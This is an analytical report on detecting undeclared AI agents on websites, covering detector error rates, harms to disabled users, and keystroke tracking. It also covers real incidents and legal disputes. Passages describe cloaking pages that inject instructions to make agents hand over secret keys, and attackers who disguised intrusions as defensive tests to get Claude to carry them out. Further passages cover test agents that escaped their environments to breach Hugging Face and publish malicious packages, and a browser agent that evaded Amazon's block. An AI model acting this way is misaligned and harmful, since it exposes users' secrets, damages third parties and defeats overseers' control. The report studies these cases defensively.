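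Imitation can also introduce new inconsistencies. In one comparison by Zhu and colleagues, adding another form of imitation made a timing rule much less accurate but raised the SVM classifier's accuracy from 88% to nearly 100%, because the added behaviour was repetitive. The agent's task success rate also fell from 56% to 45%, but the unmodified agent had succeeded 48% of the time, so imitation didn't always make agents less effective. Fayolle and colleagues found a similar problem with browser stealth modes that contradict the real browser.

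Neither side currently has a general advantage. Imitation works best against a fixed detector that relies on a few known traits. Defenders do better when they combine several kinds of evidence and can obtain recordings of the agent in its new form. The decoy servers in *Say Shibboleth* showed the same pattern. Ordering agents to lie defeated the question about the model's name but barely affected the analysis of writing style.

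It is also harder for defenders than for developers to measure their failures. A developer can see at once whether an agent has been blocked, but nothing alerts a website when it mistakes an agent for a person. If its detector stopped working after an update, the website would flag fewer visits, just as it would if fewer agents were visiting.

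## What does detection cost the people it observes?

When a website mistakes a person for an agent, that person may lose a purchase, a survey payment or access to a page. If agents are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Even when detection works correctly, it records how people type and move, and a hostile site can use it to show an agent pages its user never sees.

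### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a website receives a million sessions. Its detector catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 0.5% of people.

| | If 2% of sessions are agents | If 0.1% are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 19,800 of 20,000 | 990 of 1,000 |
| People flagged | 4,900 of 980,000 | 4,995 of 999,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 17% |

In general, if p is the share of sessions that come from agents, r is the recall and f is the false positive rate,

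precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

With this detector, half the flags are wrong when agents make up about 0.5% of sessions. The site wrongly flags almost the same number of people in both columns, but it catches far fewer agents in the second. For 90% of its flags to be right when agents make up 0.1% of sessions, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in 9,000.

An average error rate of 0.5% can also hide large differences between people. If the errors were random, somebody who made 200 visits would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. If the errors came from a lasting habit or a piece of equipment, one person in 200 might trigger an alarm on every visit while the other 199 never would.

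### What a test without false alarms can show

If a detector wrongly flags a share f of people, the chance that it flags nobody in n independent sessions is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent human sessions, no false alarms | Highest compatible rate | Wrong flags per million human sessions at that rate |
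|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 109 | 2.7% | 27,000 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The second row matches the FP-Agent experiment. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on a fifth of the recordings, which would include about 109 of the 546 human sessions. The classifier made no mistakes when it used browser and behavioural features together. But if its actual false positive rate were 2.7%, the website in the first example would flag about 26,500 people and 19,800 agents, even if agents made up 2% of sessions.

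The real uncertainty is larger because the 109 sessions came from only 56 students. Someone who pastes every answer or types unusually evenly will probably do so in every session, so a second session from the same student adds little information. If each student's sessions all gave the same result, the test would contain at most 56 independent observations, and the limit would rise to about 5%.

The paper also doesn't describe keeping all of each student's sessions in either the training data or the test data. If the sessions were divided at random, nearly every student in the test data also appeared in the training data, usually on the same computer. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise these particular students as human, which would not help it classify a stranger. To measure false alarms among strangers, researchers would have to test the classifier on people who don't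 appear in the training data.

Counting repeated tests as new evidence causes a similar problem. Choudhary and colleagues found no missed agents among roughly 154 test sessions and correctly report that the true detection rate could be as low as 97.6%. They then pool 22,990 predictions and raise this lower limit to 99.984%. But those predictions came from 2,299 sessions, each classified by ten versions of the detector. Even if all 2,299 sessions were independent, the lower limit would be only 99.84%, which allows ten times as many misses as they claim.

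### Which people do detectors flag?

Akamai, a web-security company, reports that the people its model mistook for agents tended to open a page, click one link and leave. Such short, direct visits contain little of the wandering pointer movement that the model uses to identify people. Akamai thinks training the model better could reduce these errors.

Some people look like agents on every visit because of the tools they use:

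| Tool | What a page may register | Why it resembles an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen reader, which reads pages aloud | Keyboard navigation, and clicks without pointer movement | Agents often click without moving the pointer along a path |
| Voice input | Whole phrases that appear at once | Some agents insert finished text |
| Password manager or autofill | Completed fields with few or no key presses | Claude for Chrome normally fills in fields this way |
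| Remote desktop | A data-centre address, and pointer positions that arrive in jumps | Cloud agents also run on servers |

These similarities follow from how the tools work. The main experiments on agents did not report separate error rates for people who use the tools, so the size of the problem is unknown.

The choice of human training data could make detectors more likely to mistake some people for agents. Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers recognised agents largely by the absence of events such as a stream of pointer movements or turns of the mouse wheel. People who navigate only by keyboard wouldn't produce those events either, and the classifiers had no examples of them because all the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHAs with a mouse.

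Cloudflare's description of human movement also assumes a mouse. *Introducing Precursor*, by Elmore and Wolters, describes curved paths from a pivoting wrist, a slight hand tremor and a delay between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. These are reasonable signs that a hand is moving a mouse, but somebody who controls the pointer with eye movements would not produce the same pattern.

There is better evidence on what happens when a website asks a suspected bot to solve a CAPTCHA. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which proposes a check based on thermal images, compared its system with Google's reCAPTCHA:

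| Participants | Successful reCAPTCHA attempts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 ordinary users | 82.5% | 13.3 seconds |
| Visually impaired users with glasses | 70.6% | 14.5–20 seconds, with or without glasses |
| Visually impaired users without glasses | 48.4% | |

Glasses helped these participants, so their results may not represent people who are blind. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) cites an earlier study of a sound-based alternative, audio reCAPTCHA, in which six blind participants completed only 46% of the tasks. They had to recognise eight spoken digits over voices speaking backwards.

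CAPTCHAs remain common on public websites. In September 2025, the Luxembourg government's accessibility site, accessibilite.public.lu, checked 821 of these websites and found a CAPTCHA on 101 (*CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility*, 2025). At least 53 used a version of reCAPTCHA with picture puzzles. The article notes that invisible checks such as reCAPTCHA v3 pose no accessibility problem in themselves. The problem begins when a check gives an uncertain result and the website responds with a puzzle or a refusal.

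Accurate detection can exclude disabled people too, because many of them use AI to get around inaccessible websites. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) reports that 40.6% of 1,780 respondents commonly used AI for guidance with online tasks. Nearly 95% of respondents used a screen reader because of a disability. The sample was not random, and "guidance" could mean advice from a chatbot rather than an agent that clicks. But if a blind person uses an agent to complete a form, a website that correctly detects and blocks the agent also blocks the person.

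### When a person and an agent share a session

The bot-detection company CHEQ describes a visitor who logs in, goes to a page and then asks a browser extension to finish the task. The network address and session identifier stay the same when the agent takes over. Neither "human" nor "agent" is a correct label for the whole session.

A session's average can hide a switch from a person to an agent. Suppose a person types 100 characters with the students' average inter-key latency of 120 milliseconds, and Browser Use then types another 100 at 5 milliseconds. The session's average is about 63 milliseconds, which matches neither the person's typing nor the agent's. A detector could score each part separately, but each part provides less evidence than the full session. In the FP-Agent experiment, where one visitor controlled each session throughout, accuracy took about a minute to level off even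 with both kinds of features.

In Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore report that behaviour often shifts from human to agentic and back during a session. They don't give a percentage or describe how they confirmed whether a person or an agent was in control. If Precursor briefly mistook a person for an agent, the session would also appear to shift this way.

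Which label is useful also depends on what the website's operator wants to prevent. A survey company needs to know who wrote the answers, while a shop may care only about whether the customer approved the purchase. If the shop ends the session as soon as it detects an agent, the customer may lose everything in their cart.

### What the scripts record about people

The measurements used to distinguish people from agents can also tell individual people apart. Wang and colleagues took their definitions of inter-key and hold latency from TypeNet, a system that recognises individuals by their typing. They took their pointer measurements from research on verifying computer users.

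In *TypeNet*, Acien, Morales and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on typing by 68,000 people and tested it on others. The network turns each typing sample into 128 numbers, so that samples from the same person lie close together. To verify somebody, it compares a new sample with earlier ones. With five earlier samples of 50 keystrokes each, the equal error rate among 1,000 people was 4.8%, which means the system can be set to wrongly accept 4.8% of impostors and wrongly reject 4.8% of genuine users. Testing 100,000 people raised the error rate by less than a twentieth of its value.

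The base-rate problem gives people some protection from being identified by their typing. If a tracker compared an anonymous sample with 100,000 known people and wrongly matched 5% of them, it would get about 5,000 false matches, so typing alone would rarely identify one person in so large a group. It could still confirm a guess or narrow a list that the tracker had already shortened by location or device.

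Other research suggests how much additional information such data contains:

- According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, touch gestures on a phone provide roughly 20 bits of identifying information, in principle enough to distinguish about a million people. Typing patterns can also link one person's devices.
- Tor, a network that hides a visitor's address, offers little protection if typing rhythm reveals who the visitor is, as *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) points out.
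- *Could We Distinguish Child Users from Adults Using Keystroke Dynamics?* (2015) cites two attempts to infer gender from typing. One was right for 91% of samples. The other was right for 77% of men but only 59% of women.

Cloudflare says it limits these risks. Its Precursor script sends pointer movements, keyboard timing and changes of focus to Cloudflare at regular intervals throughout a session. According to Elmore and Wolters, the script records typing rhythm but not which keys a visitor presses, and Cloudflare does not link the data to accounts or lasting profiles. Leaving out the keys probably helps, since TypeNet used them as well as the timing. But outsiders would struggle to check these claims, because Cloudflare obscures the script's code, rebuilds it for each response and processes the data on its own servers.

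Other companies already use similar access for different purposes. *Every Keystroke You Make* (Munir, Demir and colleagues, 2025) examined a sample of 15,000 websites from the million most popular. Scripts from outside companies had installed listeners that could capture keystrokes on 38.5% of the sites, and they sent captured input to an outside server on at least 3.2%. Some companies' marketing used email addresses that visitors had typed into a form but not submitted. The study did not examine agent detectors, but it shows that visitors can't assume a script that listens to their typing is used only for security.

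### Pages that only agents see

A website that recognises an agent can also attack it. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes how:

1. A user asks an agent to research something, and the agent opens a malicious website.
2. The website recognises the agent from its address, browser properties or behaviour.
3. It sends the agent a page with harmful instructions or a false request for credentials. A person who opens the same address sees a harmless page.
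4. The agent hands over the information, then completes the original task, so the user sees nothing wrong.

This technique is called cloaking. Zychlinski tested it with an internal software documentation website. When the site detected an agent, it required a secret key stored on the user's computer and supplied the command to read it. The coding tool Cursor followed these instructions whether it used Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

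Zychlinski doesn't report how many times he ran the test, and all three models are now old. Newer models often resist planted instructions, but the fake login resembles the required fields in *Say Shibboleth*, where agents usually gave their true model names. A secret key is more sensitive than a model name, so newer agents might still refuse to provide it.

An attacker can also use a much worse detector than a shop needs. The attacker loses little by missing most agents, so the malicious site can show the harmless page whenever the result is uncertain. Zychlinski therefore advises developers to vary their agents' fingerprints so that they blend in with people. This would protect users from cloaking but make agents harder for honest websites to recognise. He also proposes a design that avoids this conflict, in which the part of the agent that reads web pages has few permissions and passes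 only structured data to the part that plans.

Some defenders also plan to deceive bots. Lee and Elmore describe a "Poison" option that shows unauthorised bots false prices or stock levels to spoil the data they collect for AI training. Cloudflare planned to release it towards the end of 2026. The company intends to queue, rather than deceive, shopping agents that act for a customer. If the detector mistook one of these agents for an unauthorised bot, the customer could rely on a false price and have no reason to suspect it.

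### Do gradual responses reduce the harm?

Defenders reply that a website doesn't have to block everyone it suspects. It can use Precursor's bot score to observe, slow down or challenge a visitor. Precursor also checks whether its signals are consistent with each other, for example whether typing occurs only while a text field is selected. Elmore and Wolters argue that the extra evidence lets sites interrupt real users less often.

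Experiments support using several signals. When Choudhary and colleagues trained a classifier on only a measure of how straight the pointer's path was, it labelled every visitor an agent. With the rate of pointer events and the variation in click length, it caught every agent and labelled no person or ordinary bot as one. The human recordings came only from people using a mouse.

A second check can also reduce the share of flags that are wrong when agents are rare. In the earlier example, 0.1% of the website's sessions are agents and only 17% of its flags are right. If the website gave everyone it flagged a test that stops 90% of the flagged agents and 10% of the flagged people, it would stop 891 agents and about 500 people. Agents would then make up 64% of the visitors it stopped.

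That improvement depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents fail the test, but OpenClaw got past every defence in Fayolle and colleagues' experiment. The second is that people wrongly flagged by the first check do no worse than others on the second. A screen reader user may be more likely both to trigger the first check and to fail a picture puzzle. Proof of work would be easier for that user, which is why accessibilite.public.lu recommends it, but an agent's browser can do the same calculation.

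Some gradual responses may also make errors harder to correct. Cloudflare plans to let sites choose at random whether to block, challenge or admit suspected bots, so that bot developers can't learn the rules by trial and error. For a person flagged by mistake, the website would work on one attempt and fail on the next, which would make the problem hard to report.

Cloudflare has not published a false positive rate for Precursor, either for visitors in general or for people who use assistive technology. In their Cloudflare post, Lee and Elmore count 206 million evaluations in 24 hours, across 73,438 customer domains or parts of domains. If one evaluation in 10,000 wrongly treated a person as an agent, Precursor would make about 20,600 errors a day, though several could come from the same session.

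## What has detection caught outside the laboratory?

Companies have recognised undeclared AI agents on real websites and servers, but usually with evidence that a single website or victim doesn't have, such as traffic from many sites, an AI provider's logs, or files that an attacker exposed by accident. The clearest exception is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July 2026, it concluded that an AI agent had broken into its systems, though it didn't yet know whose agent it was.

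### What the traffic counts include

Bot-protection firms publish the largest figures on AI agents in real traffic. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion AI agent requests in the third quarter of 2026, 41.5% more than in the second, according to *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026). But DataDome counts crawlers as agents. Two Meta crawlers, which identify themselves by name when they collect pages, made 49.7% of the requests, and other companies' crawlers made some of the rest.

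DataDome counts agentic browsers, which can click and fill in forms, as a separate category. They made 12.5 million requests in August and 58.2 million in September. Even the September figure is less than 1% of the quarter's average monthly total.

Meta's Muse, which became fully available on 22 September, made a third of that month's agentic browser requests. Muse is easy to spot by its IP address because it runs its browser in the cloud. In a sample of its traffic, 99.3% of requests came from cloud or content-delivery networks, and 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as forms, logins and payments. The recorded traffic of Comet, which runs on users' own computers, fell by 65% between July and September, but this count can't show whether people used Comet less or DataDome recognised less of its traffic.

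Akamai found that verified AI crawlers were sending more POST requests, which browsers use to submit data such as a login or an order. Online shops received 44.8% of these requests over 30 days. Akamai didn't give a breakdown when Zorz (2026) asked which actions the bots performed most often, in *Somewhere in your traffic logs, a bot is doing more than looking*. A POST request can also carry a search query, so the figure doesn't show that bots were buying anything. It also covers only verified bots. In an earlier report, Akamai (2025) likewise defined AI bots partly by whether they identified themselves.

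Estimates of all bot traffic, whether or not the bots use AI, vary too. Cloudflare found that bots overtook people in June 2026 and made 57.5% of web page requests. The security company Thales put the share at 53% but said bots overtook people in 2023. An analyst at the data company PitchBook told Fortune (2026) that no provider can see activity across the whole web.

All these firms sell protection against bots, so they have a commercial interest in high numbers. They don't count agents they mistake for people, and their counts can rise because recognition has improved rather than because there are more agents. The figures are therefore better evidence of the volume of declared or easily recognised traffic than of the number of active agents.

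### Impostors in both directions

Counts that rely on names can also include ordinary bots that pretend to be AI agents. In early 2026, DataDome found 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User. When DataDome (2026) visited about 700,000 websites with a user-agent string like ChatGPT's, 79.7% let it in without a challenge, which is close to what Chen and colleagues found for popular sites.

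*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a more harmful impostor, which the security company Cequence found in October 2026. In one week, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular consumer AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The attackers were trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, which is called credential stuffing. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents Cequence counted across five industries that week.

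The behaviour was enough to identify an attack, whatever software was behind it. If the agent published addresses or signatures, a marketplace that checked them could have rejected the visits without studying behaviour.

Cequence also found the reverse case, a real agent that looked like an ordinary desktop browser. The day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent in September, new automated traffic appeared on a telecom company's websites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The visitors signed in, passed the second login check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts.

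The speed of a browser update distinguished the suspicious traffic from the telecom company's customers. The customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, while its share of the suspicious traffic rose from almost nothing to about 98% in 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator had updated a fleet of cloud browsers.

This method doesn't depend on odd clicks or false headers, so it could work even if each visit looks normal. But it requires many visits and an update, so it can't classify the first visitor. It also shows only that one operator controls the browsers. The link to an AI agent is based on the launch date and the visitors' behavior. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

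Cequence argues that sites should judge what a session does rather than rely on bot scores. At one consumer brand, its behavioural analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts in 31 days, and about 82% of that traffic had scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. Cequence sells this kind of analysis, and the figures don't show how many legitimate logins it blocked.

### Cloudflare and Perplexity

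In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of visiting websites in disguise. Some Cloudflare customers had blocked both of Perplexity's declared bots, but Perplexity could still access their content. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, explain how they tested this:

1. They bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and that outsiders had no obvious way to find.
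2. They banned all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots.
3. They asked Perplexity about the sites, and it gave details of their content.
4. They examined the visits. When they blocked the declared bot, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome on a Mac, from changing addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges.

For comparison, the team ran the same test on ChatGPT, whose bot read robots.txt and stopped crawling. When the team lifted the ban but showed the bot a block page, it stopped again, and no disguised visitor followed.

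Cloudflare then used network signals and machine learning to fingerprint the disguised crawler. It reported 3 to 6 million stealth requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bot. It also removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused it with Browserbase, the cloud browser company. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said it used Browserbase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and that it visited sites to answer users' questions rather than to crawl the web. Perplexity also suggested that Cloudflare might have "needed a clever publicity moment", and complained that Cloudflare had hidden its methods (Daring Fireball, 2025).

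This reply casts more doubt on the daily total than on the experiment. Perplexity's answers contained material from sites that almost nobody else knew about, so it must have obtained that material somehow, possibly through Browserbase. But the daily total is accurate only if the fingerprint belonged to Perplexity alone. If Perplexity's figure is right, about 99% of the requests came from Browserbase's other customers. Castle couldn't distinguish Browserbase from other Playwright programs in the cloud, so such a mix-up is plausible.

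Cloudflare could connect the disguised visits to Perplexity because anyone can ask Perplexity a question and compare the answer with a website's content. A defender can't run this test on an attacker's private agent.

### Intrusions seen by the provider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected as the AI's provider. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group it considers sponsored by the Chinese state was using Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

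The attackers told Claude it was helping with defensive security tests and split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity. During a ten-day investigation, the company banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so it is unclear how long the attackers worked unnoticed.

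Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based partly on the pace, which peaked at several operations per second. The estimate is also based on Claude reading much more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining it to a person.

A victim could not compare what Claude read with what it wrote. The attackers mainly used ordinary open-source tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which can send several requests a second whether a model, a person or a script starts them. A victim could therefore detect the attack without knowing that a model was choosing the steps. Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, so it could not have kept following the operation if the attackers had switched to another company's model.

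### Intrusions seen through the attacker's files

In another campaign, the attacker's own agent exposed the evidence. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a Chinese-speaking attacker was running a DeepSeek model in the harness Hermes Agent and sending it orders through Telegram, a messaging app. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which gave outsiders access to the attacker's settings, access keys, target lists and session logs.

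Researchers could then read the attacker's instructions to the models, as one of Unit 42's directors told IT Brew. In a session from 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded published code for attacking a program called Langflow and searched for vulnerable servers. When it found that the attack needed a setting its target lacked, it looked for a more promising program to attack and tried again.

None of these autonomous attempts succeeded. The confirmed successes, including data theft from three organisations and commands run on 11 servers, came from operations that Unit 42 classifies as manual. A victim who learned that this attacker used an AI agent would have been wrong to assume that the agent had carried out the break-in.

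Without the exposed files, a victim would have had only requests and commands as evidence. Pasquini and colleagues designed their honeypots for this situation.

OpenAI had independently noticed some of the activity. Its safeguards refused requests, and before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI disabled an account that it believes belonged to the campaign. The attacker had tried to hide from Western providers by routing traffic from Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a relay.

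The security company OpenAnalysis obtained similar evidence from a computer that attackers had taken over and used to run Claude and Codex. According to VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation*, the investigation began when somebody handed over the computer for analysis. It contained prompts, session logs and records of policy violations. Like Unit 42, the investigators identified the agents from the machine that ran them rather than from traces on the attackers' targets.

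### The 2026 test-environment incidents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion into the company's systems that was driven "end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The company detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face did not know at the time who was responsible.

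The intruder turned out to be a group of OpenAI's agents that had left a test environment. The discovery led Anthropic to check its own tests. The dates of the intrusion and of OpenAI's log search come from the security company Rescana.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face began |
| 13 July | Hugging Face contained it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in |
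| 18–19 July | OpenAI found supporting evidence in its internal logs |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic began to review its own tests |
| 30 July | Anthropic disclosed three incidents |
| August | Anthropic found a fourth, from January |

Hugging Face announced within five days that the intruder was an AI agent. The public did not learn whose agent it was until OpenAI disclosed it after ten days. OpenAI states in its technical report that it detected the unexpected behaviour and investigated. It attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model it had never released. No outsider could have had recordings of that model, so a classifier trained on known models could not have named it.

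Greyling, in *Hugging Face & OpenAI Security Incident*, counts more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. If the attack lasted 48 hours, that is about one action every ten seconds, day and night. A person could hardly keep up this pace, but a script could. An investigator would also need signs that the intruder adapted to what it found to rule out a script.

OpenAI's admission confirmed that Hugging Face was right, so this is one of the few real cases with a known answer. But one success is little evidence of how often victims are right.

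Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing its own records. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review. The models' activity had been visible from outside. One model reached a production database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

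PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Only six were involved in the three incidents, and the earliest incident dated from April (Willison, 2026), so it had gone unrecognised for about three months.

Even this review missed an incident. Anthropic says it relied on an AI agent to search the records, and that the search overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One transcript showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January, so Anthropic had missed the intrusion for about seven months despite having records that no outsider has. The company's full account covers a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts,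 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

### Moltbook and the reverse question

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026, observers had to detect human involvement. The site attracted worldwide attention when its agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and write manifestos against humanity. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify which accounts people were steering.

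The method relies on a feature of OpenClaw, the harness that Moltbook's agents used. A timer wakes each agent at regular intervals, at least four hours apart on Moltbook, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which disrupts this rhythm. Li measured the disruption with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

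Suppose one account posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another at intervals of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours. Both average four hours, but the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.18 for the first and 1.21 for the second. Li classified accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as influenced by people.

Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous, 54.8% as influenced by people, and the rest as in between. Another 46,094 accounts had posted too little to classify. Li also traced six widely reported topics to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account.

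Nobody knows how accurate these labels are, because Li had no accounts known to be steered or autonomous to check them against. Posting rhythm also wasn't significantly associated with promotional language or with the characteristics of the account's owner. The main evidence for the method therefore comes from the period after a security breach took Moltbook offline and reset every agent's login.

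In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, since people steering their agents would notice the reset and log in again first. But Li also found that the share of autonomous accounts rose to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and explains that autonomous agents needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before human operators did. These explanations contradict each other. The length of the outage is also uncertain, because Li gives it as 44 hours but the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart.

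An agent can also act at irregular times without human help, for example if it replies whenever something interesting appears. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active persistent agents on Moltbook and found irregular timing in 99 of them. Contrary to Li, it concluded that the accounts were automated, because the typical gap between actions was under four minutes and often under one. It counted comments as well as posts, whereas Li counted only posts.

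In Li's initial dataset, four accounts wrote about a third of the comments, nearly all on one day. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li attributes this to scripts under common control, so a sudden burst of activity can come from automation as well as from a person's intervention.

Stronger evidence that people could steer the agents came from Moltbook's unsecured database. As Li recounts, researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could post directly as any agent. These findings show that people could control agents on a large scale, but not which posts people wrote.

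## Can laws and overseers rely on detection without cooperation?

Detection without cooperation can justify blocking a visitor or opening an investigation. It can rarely prove by itself that somebody broke a law, because the traces point to a product or a model, while the law holds a person or a company responsible. How accurate a detector has to be depends on what people do with its answer:

| Use | What somebody has to establish | Errors it can tolerate |
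|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a duty to disclose | An AI dealt with a person without saying so, and who is responsible | Many missed cases, very few false accusations |
| Enforcing a site's terms | An agent used the site, and whose it was | More for a block than for a lawsuit |
| Counting agents | How many there are, in a stated unit | Many, if the error rates are known and stable |
| Finding an agent that nobody controls or admits to running | Where it runs, and that nobody is in charge of it | As many false leads as investigators can check |

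### Laws that require disclosure

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists, among the systems it covers, AI that deals directly with people and AI that generates synthetic content. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

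The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). The amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, as the National Law Review points out, not the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. It also gave providers of systems already on the market before 2 August more time, until 2 December, to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), but that deadline has now passed.

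Neither duty clearly requires an agent to announce itself to a website. When an agent fills in an airline's booking form, it deals with the airline's software, and its own user already knows it is an AI. The first duty could apply if the agent messaged someone selling a second-hand bicycle. A machine-readable mark might show that an AI wrote a forum post, but clicks have no content to mark.

Article 50 doesn't say how to find violators either. For products on the market, regulators hardly need detection. EU product-safety rules, which also cover AI systems, let authorities obtain a product under a cover identity and test it. A regulator could subscribe to an agent, send it to negotiate with a test account and read its messages. Those messages would be much better evidence than a classifier's score. But this method can't work for a private agent that nobody sells. In that case, a detector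 could at best help the regulator decide where to look.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity, if the aim is to deceive that person into a purchase or to influence a vote. A clear disclosure protects the bot's operator. A detector can't establish the intent the law requires. The law's definition of a bot is also hard to apply from outside, because it covers only accounts where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. Li's attempt to sort Moltbook accounts by their posting rhythm shows how uncertain that judgment can be. The law places no duty on hosting companies or internet providers to look for bots.

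### Can a website make agents announce themselves?

A website can use a contract to impose requirements that these laws don't. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, and its lawsuit against Perplexity over the Comet browser is the main test of whether a site can enforce such a rule. The dates up to the lawsuit come from PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, which relies on Amazon's complaint.

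| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Amazon objected to a Perplexity feature that placed orders through accounts run by Perplexity, which agreed to stop |
| 4 August 2025 | Amazon, having noticed Comet's agent in its store, told Perplexity that agents must be open about what they are |
| 19 August 2025 | Amazon blocked the agent from customer accounts; within 24 hours, an updated Comet got past the block |
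| 4 November 2025 | Amazon sued |
| 9 March 2026 | A federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued |
| 4 August 2026 | The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order |
| 10 September 2026 | The Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to stop Perplexity |
| 21 September 2026 | Amazon filed an amended complaint |

Amazon detected Comet without Perplexity's help. Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, so Amazon's engineers analysed network traffic and browser data to distinguish the agent's browser fingerprint from those of ordinary customers. Amazon claimed damages "well in excess of $260,000". Its first complaint relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and a similar California law. For a claim like this one, the CFAA requires a loss of at least $5,000 in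 a year. Amazon used its investigation as evidence and counted the cost of it as part of its loss.

Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025) argues that a service needs agents to disclose themselves so that it can monitor them and restrict those that endanger customers' data or make shopping worse. As an example of worse shopping, it says that Perplexity's Comet browser didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. Amazon's complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), accuses Perplexity of purposely configuring Comet not to identify its agent's activity, and says that other browsers with agents use their own user-agent strings. That practice was far from universal, since Wang and colleagues describe the strings of many browsing agents as generic.

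Perplexity answered that an agent acting for a user has the user's rights. "Your AI assistant must be indistinguishable from you," it wrote in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025). It also argued that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising income, because an agent doesn't look at sponsored products the way a shopper does. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the user-agent string Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon block the agent as well as identify it. Perplexity therefore had a practical reason to refuse, apart from its argument about users' rights.

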